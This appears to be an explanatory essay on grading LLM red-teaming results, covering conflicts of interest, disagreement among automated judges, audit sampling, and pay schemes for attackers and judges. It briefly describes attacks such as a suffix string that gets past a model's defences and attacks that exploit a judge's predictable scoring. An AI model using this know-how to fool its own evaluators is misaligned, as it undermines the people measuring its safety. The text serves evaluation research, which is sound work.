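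Counting a reply as a violation when any one judge objects protects minority judgments that a majority vote can override, but it also produces more false violations. If each of three judges independently flags 5% of acceptable replies by mistake, 14% of those replies will get at least one flag, whereas only 0.7% will get flags from a majority. With a model that rarely fails, many of the violations recorded under the single-objection rule would therefore be false. Matching the judge to the harm avoids some of this trade-off, because the person most likely to recognise an insult can no longer be outvoted by people who don't.

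### Tired, unqualified or loyal judges

An attacker reads one conversation she shaped herself, while a judge may read dozens by strangers. The judge's attention probably slips at times, especially when most conversations contain no violation. *STAR* included rest breaks and a way to opt out, but there is little direct evidence on how much fatigue lowers red-team judges' accuracy, so it is hard to say whether such precautions are enough.

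Missing expertise is easier to demonstrate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared harm ratings for differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Some ratings differed by 100 points for the same dangerous content. Someone who can't assess instructions about a nuclear reactor may react to alarming words instead. An attacker without the relevant knowledge would have the same problem, so this is a reason to have an expert review technical cases, whoever graded them first, rather than to prefer self-grading in general.

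Outside judges may also have loyalties. Forensic experts leaned towards the side that had hired them even when paid a flat fee, and a judge who depends on a developer for work could do the same. Judges described as independent can also have fairly close ties to the people whose attacks they grade. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed red-teaming researchers, eight of whom had used some form of human evaluation. One had recruited crowdworkers, while others relied on students or collaborators from their own institutions. The interviewers found no common standard for choosing judges. A student who grades a supervisor's new attack gains nothing directly from a high success rate, but probably knows which result the supervisor would like.

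These weaknesses make outside judges less accurate but don't necessarily bias them in the attacker's favour. When comparing two models, an uninformed or tired judge may still treat both alike, which a judge who works for one of the developers may not do.

### Can a program do it?

Automated judges earn no fee and don't get tired, and researchers already rely on them heavily. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a trained classifier, 35 used a language model as a judge, 14 searched for refusal phrases and only 13 used human annotators. Many papers combined several methods. In 18 papers, the researchers used an existing model to determine what counted as harmful.

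The eight automated judges that Wan and colleagues compared all graded the same outputs. These came from 520 harmful requests in a popular dataset and two automated attacks on two of Meta's Llama models. The 1,040 responses that Ruyuan Wan, the first author, labelled came from one of those attacks, which adds a string of characters to each request to get past the model's defences. The eight judges' success rates for this attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some of them, with Wan's own, were:

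| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, with written criteria and a yes/no answer | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher who used the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was the safer model, and one who used the moderation tool could conclude the opposite. Wan's labels show little difference. (The classifier's gap between the models was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the moderation tool's was.)

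All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and all eight accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that Wan had labelled successful. The judges therefore agreed on nearly all the failed attacks but disagreed on most of the successful ones, which determine the violation rate.

Some disagreements came from plain mistakes. The moderation tool, which reads the response but not the request, flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Other disagreements reflected different ideas of success. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded somebody's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody. Judges that test for compliance with the request will count more successes than judges that test for potential harm.

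Even the cutoff on a rating scale can change the measured success rate. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some researchers do, gave 1.3%.

The study's main limitation is that one person, Wan, produced all the human labels. Wan wrote the criterion after a trial run, fixed it before labelling and didn't see the automated verdicts. But another reader might classify some responses differently, particularly for fake news, and reclassifying just ten of the 48 successes as failures would lower the overall rate from 4.6% to 3.7%. So the study can't establish how close any program comes to human judgment in general. Wan's labels don't affect the evidence that the programs contradict each other, or the fact that a refusal to explain bomb-making is a refusal. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models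 may judge better.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found similar instability in Garak, a free program that attacks a model and grades the results. They kept the attacks and responses fixed and replaced Garak's usual judges, most of which look for set words or patterns, with a language model. In 22 of 25 categories of attack, the old and new judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses. In one category they disagreed on 97%. Two judges choosing at random would disagree only half the time, so these must have been applying nearly opposite tests.

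Erez and colleagues then had a second language model check the responses without seeing the earlier verdicts. Selecting better judges for the unstable categories raised accuracy, measured against this model's verdicts, from 72% to 89%. They checked the model against some human labels, but the percentages mainly measure agreement with the model.

### Attacks on the judge

Using a program as the judge removes the judge's conflict of interest but not the attacker's, and the attacker can exploit a judge whose verdicts are predictable. Some automated attacks use a judge's scores to choose the next prompt. Such an attack may find a way to make the model behave badly, or just a kind of reply that the judge wrongly scores as a failure.

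It can even happen without any aiming. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000. If an attack generates 1,000 replies to a request and counts as successful when the judge flags any of them, its chance of a false success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so a judge that is right 99.9% of the time about each acceptable reply would still report success on most requests, even if the model never failed.

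*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated judges with thousands of human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance overall. On one model, the attack that generates many replies looked like the most successful, but it dropped to last place after the researchers allowed for false alarms. The near-chance result leaves out the many obvious refusals, on which the judges would have scored well, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. The labels also recorded whether the model had complied with the request, not whether the instructions it gave would have worked.

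Adding more judges of the same kind didn't solve the problem. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. They missed the same things, like the two outsiders who had never heard of the interaction between lithium and ibuprofen.

Human attackers could also learn patterns in an automated judge's scoring if they see the score after every message and earn money when it rises. Participants in the Prolific experiments on novelty bonuses saw these scores and were paid for raising them, though few seem to have simply asked the model to repeat an insult. An automated judge can stop attackers from grading their own attempts, but if they can earn money from its mistakes, someone still has to read a sample of the winning replies.

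### What only the attacker can tell the judge

The attacker is the best source on what she was trying to do and what a reader needs to know. She can identify the reply she considers a failure, explain a slang word or point to an earlier message that changes the reply's meaning. NIST collected some of this in its pilot by asking red-teamers what their strategy was, whether they had changed it and how often a violation had been obvious. In *STAR*, attackers recorded which groups a conversation had mentioned, the kind of information an organiser needs to find a suitable judge. A short description from the attacker can also warn the judge about distressing material.

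Only some of her evidence, such as "I mentioned lithium in my second message," can be checked. Her statement "I was really asking about myself" may help a reader interpret an ambiguous question, but it can't make the chatbot responsible for something she never conveyed. Someone else should assess her opinion that the reply was harmful.

The final verdict should therefore come from someone who has the attacker's information and the necessary expertise, but not her stake in the result. The attacker can still grade her own attacks for her own use, since she can't wait a week to decide what to try next. Sometimes no other qualified judge will be available, for example when only one person on a project speaks the language of the attack. Her verdict may then be the best available, but the organiser should report it as a claimed failure until another speaker of the language has read the conversation.

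## Which arrangements give sounder violation data?

If the attacker's verdict shouldn't be final, an organiser has to decide who gives the final verdict, what that person may see and how to pay everyone involved. In a proposal published through ZEW, a German economic research institute, Rehse and colleagues name the roles of attacker, judge, organiser and developer and set out how to keep them separate.

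### Keeping the four roles apart

In their scheme, the developer commissions an independent organiser, and attackers earn more for outputs that are more harmful and more novel. Judges also check that the attack fits the situation under test. An invented news story, for example, is a failure in a news service but not in a tool for writing fiction.

Rehse and colleagues also want the exercise to measure how hard it is to elicit a violation, for instance by the money or skill required. A 5% violation rate is much more reassuring if specialists spent a week on each attack than if beginners spent ten minutes.

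Some parts of the proposal have more support than others. Rehse and colleagues later tested a bonus for novelty and found that it made attackers less successful. No known study has tested the separation of roles as a whole. The brief explains what attackers should be paid for, but not how to pay the judges.

The developer would pay, as companies do for their own financial audits. ZEW's *Artificial Intelligence Needs to Be Secure* adds that an exercise gets more expensive as it finds more failures, so developers would have a reason to make their models safer beforehand. But they would also have a reason to choose an organiser whose judges reject many claims. In the Gujarat pollution trial, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported false passes. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for somebody else to choose the organiser.

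The brief mainly calls for independence from the developer, while ZEW's press release calls for independent entities in all four roles. The difference matters because an organiser can also have a stake in the results. A company that sells red-teaming looks better when it finds many failures, so if it hires the judges itself, it may prefer ones who readily accept failures as valid.

### From the written rule to the verdict

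Separating the roles doesn't specify what each person does. A full procedure could have seven steps, some supported by evidence, though often from another field, and others only by reasoning.

| Step | Tested or only reasoned? |
|---|---|
| 1. The organiser writes the criteria before any attack | Partly tested: Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general |
| 2. The attacker records an aim, the context and a claim | Reasoned |
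| 3. Judges grade without seeing the claim or the bonus | Tested in clinical trials, with mixed results, but not in red-teaming |
| 4. Judges also receive attacks that nobody claimed | Reasoned |
| 5. A third person settles disagreements | Used in *STAR*, but not tested against correct answers |
| 6. Both sides can appeal | Reasoned |
| 7. The organiser publishes the method and the counts | Reasoned |

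**Criteria.** Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) advises organisers to define success clearly, so that everyone can agree when the red team has found a flaw. In the invented example of Ines and the rule against financial advice, the organiser could have written: "A reply breaks the rule if it recommends a product or an amount to this user, even if it also suggests an adviser." Under that wording, the remark that £4,000 would be a sensible amount breaks the rule, but the general point about inflation doesn't. People could still disagree about whether "many people prefer a broad index fund" recommends a product to her. The organiser should try the wording on some old transcripts, fix the gaps and then leave it unchanged until the exercise is over.

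Companies shouldn't necessarily write the criteria by themselves. Rehse argued at the ZEW event that assessing a model's behaviour sometimes involves value judgments, so industry interests alone shouldn't settle the details.

A written definition may also change the attacks. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, 15.1% of attacks succeeded when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. An organiser who wants to compare two exercises should therefore avoid adding a definition to the second.

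Before the conversation, Ines writes down which rule she will try to break. Afterwards, she marks the reply that came closest to breaking it and lists any facts the judge will need, such as "I said in my second message that I need the money in the spring". Her last step is to record whether she thinks the attack worked. She should do all this for every attack, including failures, because if she wrote notes only for successes, the judge could infer her claim from the presence of a note.

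Having attackers state their aim first also makes the violation count more reliable. An attacker who can decide afterwards which of twenty rules was broken has twenty chances of finding something. Unplanned failures are valuable, but the organiser should count them separately.

With **blind judges**, the organiser hides the attacker's name, verdict and bonus from the judge, and the model's name if possible. This takes almost no effort. The organiser also edits remarks such as "this is obviously advice" out of the attacker's note. The judge reads the transcript and records a verdict, then reads the note and may revise the verdict. The organiser keeps both verdicts, because a note can persuade as well as inform.

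Judges should receive a random mix of claimed and unclaimed attacks in the same format, so that they can catch failures the red-teamers missed and don't come to expect a violation every time.

In **adjudication**, two judges read each conversation independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The third judge must also be motivated to be honest and careful, which is why Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, object to remedies that rely on rating other people's ratings. But the third judge has less to read. If the first two disagree about 15% of 200 conversations, the third reads only 30, and an organiser can more easily find a trustworthy person to read 30 conversations than 200.

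**Appeals.** In bug bounties, the company that rejected a report may also decide the appeal, so a red-team organiser should send appeals to someone who didn't make the original decision. Developers should be able to appeal as well as attackers. Suppose judges uphold 75 of 100 claims and the attackers appeal against the 25 rejections. If five appeals succeed, the share of upheld claims rises to 80%, but nobody has reviewed the original 75 again, and some of those may be wrong too. If the developer can challenge upheld claims, or the organiser reopens a random sample of them, the rate can fall as well as rise.

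### Correcting the rate with an audit

Reading every attack twice takes a lot of time. To estimate a violation rate, an organiser can instead have judges read a random sample, as long as it includes both claimed and unclaimed attacks.

Suppose red-teamers carry out 1,000 attacks and claim success in 350. The organiser draws 100 of the 350 claims at random, and judges uphold 75. They also read 100 of the 650 unclaimed attacks and find 5 violations. The corrected rate is

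0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.295

or 29.5%, instead of the 35% that the attackers reported. An organiser who audited only the claims would have arrived at about 26%.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples, is

√(0.35² × 0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.65² × 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 percentage points. The true rate, by the judges' standard, therefore probably lies between 25% and 34%.

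The attackers' verdicts are biased but still useful, because they sort the conversations into one group with many violations and another with few. Sampling from each group gives a more precise estimate for the same number of readings. If the organiser had ignored the verdicts and drawn 200 conversations from the whole 1,000, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points. Matching the precision of the split sample would have taken about 480 readings.

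Checking the attacks that attackers don't claim as successes matters more when the model rarely fails. Suppose attackers claim 60 successes in 1,000 attacks. Judges read all 60 and uphold 20, then read 100 of the other 940 and find no violations. The estimated violation rate is 2%. But if 3% of the unclaimed attacks were violations, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty, so the true rate could be nearly 5%. Judges would need to read about 280 unclaimed conversations and find no violations to bring that upper limit down to about 3%.

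**Judges' mistakes.** An audit estimates how the judges would have graded all 1,000 attacks, and some of those grades could be wrong. If judges wrongly flag 3% of acceptable replies, about three of the five violations in the unclaimed sample could be mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend statistical corrections where judges make different errors on different systems, but an organiser first has to know the error rates.

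The audit corrects the rate but not the labels on unaudited conversations. In the example, the 250 unaudited claims would include about 60 false ones, and the 550 unaudited failures would include nearly 30 missed violations. A developer who wants to train on the data should have every label checked first, or at least use only the checked part.

### When does a false claim stop paying?

An audit can also discourage people from making false claims on purpose. Suppose an attacker earns a bonus b for each claim and pays a penalty L, as well as losing the bonus, if an audit rejects it. The organiser audits a share a of the claims, and u is the chance that reviewers wrongly uphold a false one. On average, a false claim earns

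b − a(1 − u)(b + L)

because the attacker receives the bonus unless an audit catches the claim, in which case the bonus goes and the penalty is due. The claim stops paying when

a > b / ((1 − u)(b + L))

With a bonus of $2, a penalty of $6 and a 20% chance that reviewers uphold a false claim, the organiser would have to audit more than 2/(0.8 × 8), or about 31%, of the claims for false ones to lose money on average. If the penalty were only $2, the organiser would have to audit more than 62%.

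Without a penalty, no amount of auditing makes false claims unprofitable. Even if reviewers read every claim, they wrongly accept one false claim in five, so each false claim earns 40 cents on average.

The formula describes someone who cares only about money and knows the claim is false, so it doesn't cover sincere mistakes. Many people wouldn't lie for $2, so less auditing might be enough in practice.

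### Why fines are unfair when harm is disputed

The same penalty also falls on honest attackers. If reviewers wrongly reject a true claim with probability w, the claim earns

b − aw(b + L)

on average. With the figures above, an audit share of 31.25% and a w of 30%, a true claim is worth $1.25 instead of $2. If w is 90%, the attacker loses 25 cents on average by reporting a real failure.

Such rejection rates are possible where people disagree about harm, as they did about stereotypes in the Adversarial Nibbler contest. A fine would then penalise the people who had recognised the harm. It would also be heavy for crowdworkers, since $6 is most of what Anthropic's MTurk attackers earned for five conversations.

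An organiser can instead pay bonuses only after validation and charge nothing for rejected claims. In the example, a false claim would still earn 40 cents on average, but the organiser can reduce this by requiring two judges to agree. If the judges' mistakes were independent, both would accept a false claim only 4% of the time, and it would earn 8 cents on average. However, the stricter test would also reject more true claims.

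A simpler solution is to pay attackers by the hour, with no bonus. Attackers then gain nothing from a false claim unless it shortens their work or makes them more likely to be invited back. An organiser who worries that attackers will stop trying can add a modest bonus for validated failures. Either way, organisers should sanction only conduct that nobody could honestly defend, such as repeatedly claiming success when the model had plainly refused.

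### Paying the judges

A judge's pay should not depend on the verdict. If "violation" and "no violation" carry the same fee, a judge can still earn more per hour by giving whichever answer is quicker, so both should require a short reason. The organiser also shouldn't choose judges for the next exercise according to how many claims they upheld.

Hourly pay is also better than a fee per conversation. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) give the example of someone who labels websites for an advertiser and can earn more per hour by rushing through them. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, but the organiser still needs a way to notice a judge who isn't reading the conversations.

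Random checks are one possibility. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme in which a trusted person grades a random share of the same material. The judge earns a reward for matching the trusted grade on those items and a fixed amount for everything else. In the simplest version, careful reading pays if

share checked > cost of effort / (reward × gain in accuracy)

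Suppose careful reading costs a judge effort worth 40p per conversation, and the reward for matching the trusted grade is £4. A careful judge matches it 90% of the time and a careless one 50%. To make careful reading worth the effort, the organiser has to check more than a quarter of the conversations (0.40/(4 × 0.4)).

If only 4% of the conversations contain a violation, a judge who always answers "no violation" matches 96% of the trusted grades without reading anything. To correct for this, the organiser can include more known violations among the checked conversations, so that about half contain one. Gao and colleagues instead take money from the judge when her report on one conversation matches the trusted grade on an unrelated one. A judge who always gives the same answer loses as much from these matches as she gains from matching the trusted grades on the conversations she was judging.

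Gao and colleagues report that a similar scheme, in which students graded each other's work and teaching assistants were the trusted graders, worked well over three years of a large class. But this approach depends on the trusted grades being right on average. If the trusted person doesn't recognise a regional insult, the scheme pays judges to overlook it too.

### Rewarding honest judgment without an answer key

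Sometimes nobody can provide trusted grades, for instance because the only two available speakers of a language are both already judges. Peer prediction is a family of methods for such cases that pay each judge based on how her report relates to someone else's.

Paying judges to agree with each other, the obvious method, can penalize honesty. Miller and colleagues show why with an example about product reviews that also applies to red-teaming. Suppose half of the model's replies are safe and half are unsafe, and judges see no violation in 85% of the safe replies and 45% of the unsafe ones. A judge who sees a violation can calculate that the next judge has a 54% chance of seeing none. If she is paid for agreement, she can expect to earn more by reporting "no violation."

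Miller and colleagues' solution is to pay for prediction instead of agreement. The judge simply reports what she saw, and the organiser uses her report to calculate a forecast of another judge's report:

| Her report | Forecast that the other judge reports no violation | Forecast that the other judge reports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 54% | 46% |
| No violation | 71% | 29% |

Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other judge's report. A judge who saw a violation scores −0.69 on average if she reports it and −0.75 if she doesn't. She therefore earns more by reporting honestly, as long as she expects the other judge to be honest. The organiser can add a fixed sum so that nobody owes money.

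The difference is only 0.06 points, so the organiser would have to pay £10 per point to make honesty worth 60p per conversation. The payment for reporting "no violation" would then vary by about £9 depending on what the other judge said, which few people would like. The organiser also has to know in advance how often judges see violations in safe and unsafe replies, which is roughly what the exercise is supposed to find out.

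Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, need much less information. They reward two judges for agreeing on a conversation, then subtract the agreement one would expect from their answers on other conversations. Suppose each judge reports 20 violations in 100 conversations and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so the average reward is 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22 units. If both always answer "no violation", they agree every time, but chance agreement is also 100%, and they earn nothing. (Cohen's kappa starts with the same subtraction.)

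In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, careful, honest reporting pays judges at least as much as any other equilibrium, meaning any other set of habits that no judge gains by abandoning alone. The model assumes that each conversation has a right answer and that careful judges are at least as likely to find it as to miss it. These assumptions may suit a question such as whether a reply names a drug dose, but they poorly suit an insult that most judges don't recognise.

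Several things can still go wrong:

- **Everyone may settle on another answer.** *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme has a dishonest equilibrium that pays as much as honesty. If all the judges swapped the two answers, for example, they would agree just as often.
- **Judges may use a shortcut.** Suppose half of the replies open with an apology, and every judge reports "violation" whenever there isn't one. They agree perfectly, chance agreement is 50%, and each earns 0.50 units, more than twice the 0.22 for honest reading. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the judges' own reports can always avoid this problem unless the organiser knows the pattern of honest answers in advance.
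- **Violations may be too rare.** If two perfect judges each find violations in 2% of conversations, they agree every time, but chance agreement is already 96%. Their reward is only 0.04 units, which may not cover the effort of reading.
- **The payment may not depend on what the judge saw.** *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, describes an automated attempt to design such a scheme for honest grading. An internal reviewer rejected it because the score was independent of the grader's own observation, so it couldn't reward honesty.

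Experiments don't settle how serious these problems are. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges the disagreement but finds the evidence for a real problem compelling.

Researchers also disagree about random checks, the main alternative. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss them as very wasteful at the scale required. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of paying for the items left unchecked, peer prediction and a fixed payment. For every peer-prediction scheme they examined, the fixed payment needed no more checking and usually gave a stronger guarantee of honesty. This is because peer prediction can reward a judge for matching lazy colleagues, and the checks must then outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reading.

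Most red-team organisers can find somebody to regrade a few conversations, so fixed pay with random checks is probably the better choice. Peer prediction is more useful as a warning against paying judges simply for agreeing with each other.

### What should the organiser publish?

In the audit example, readers need only a few counts to recalculate the 29.5% violation rate and its uncertainty. Judges read 100 of the 350 claims and upheld 75, and they read 100 of the 650 unclaimed attacks and found 5 violations. Readers who see only "29.5%" can't tell whether anyone looked at the unclaimed attacks.

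*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks of each exercise what counted as success, which model the red team attacked, at what stage of its development and with which risks in mind. For a reader who wants to know whether somebody's stake affected the data, the organiser should also publish:

- the instructions and the criteria, with the date of any change
- who attacked, judged and organised, and who paid them
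- everything that affected pay, including bonuses, time limits and whether a claim ended the task
- the number of attempts allowed, and whether the rate counts attempts, conversations or requests
- the number of disagreements between judges, and of appeals in each direction, with their results
- the judges' error rates for each model, if the organiser measured them

The instructions belong on the list because they can affect the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed those odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They think a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions. If publishing the exact text would help people misuse a model, they suggest describing the instructions instead, for example by their length, examples,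 definitions of harm and the role they give participants.

Organisers should also keep every transcript and every individual grade, even if they can't publish them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with success rates often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed records, so they had to run new experiments.

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, but this does not by itself require independent grading. Rehse and colleagues found in 2024 that the Act left the testing method to codes of practice and harmonised standards. They urged the drafters to require independent testers, separate roles and standardised reporting.

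*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's regulator of online services, describes red-teaming as attacking a model to see whether it produces harmful content and then fixing the weaknesses. The description doesn't specify who decides whether the content was harmful. In the United States, NIST used separate annotators in its ARIA pilot, but the pilot doesn't oblige anyone else to do the same.

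### Three versions at different prices

Few organisers need every step for every exercise. The times given for the versions below assume five minutes per reading and exclude attacks, arbitration and appeals.

| | Cheap | Middling | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding problems during development | Comparing versions of a model | Publishing a safety claim or satisfying a regulator |
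| Attacks | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Judges | A colleague who took no part in the attack | Two outsiders | Two outsiders with relevant expertise, whom the developer didn't choose |
| What they read | 50 claimed and 50 unclaimed attacks | 100 claimed and 100 unclaimed attacks | All attacks |
| Reading time | About 8 hours | About 33 hours | About 167 hours |
| Attackers' pay | Normal salary | Hourly | Hourly, perhaps with a bonus for validated failures |
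| Disagreements | Not applicable, with one judge | A third judge decides | A third judge decides, and both sides can appeal |
| Publication | Counts for internal use | Counts, criteria and instructions | Everything on the list above, with an outside check of rejected claims |

Almost any team can use the version that relies on a colleague. If attackers and judges behaved as in the audit example, its standard error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect that a rate of 35% should have been 25%. But the colleague works for the same developer and may want the same result as the attacker or the developer, so the rate is suitable for internal decisions but not for advertising.

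The middling version removes most of that problem but requires about four times as much reading. Before comparing two models, the organiser should repeat the audit for each, because attackers may over-claim more on one than on the other. The difference between two rates is also less certain than either rate. With a standard error of 2.1 points for each model, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

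In the high-stakes version, judges read every conversation, so the audit adds no sampling error, but most of the extra money pays for independence and expertise. Two judges who both lack the relevant knowledge will miss the same kinds of failures whether they read 200 conversations or 1,000. If the budget can't cover qualified judges for every attack, an organiser who wants an accurate rate would do better to hire them for a random sample than to hire unqualified judges for every attack.
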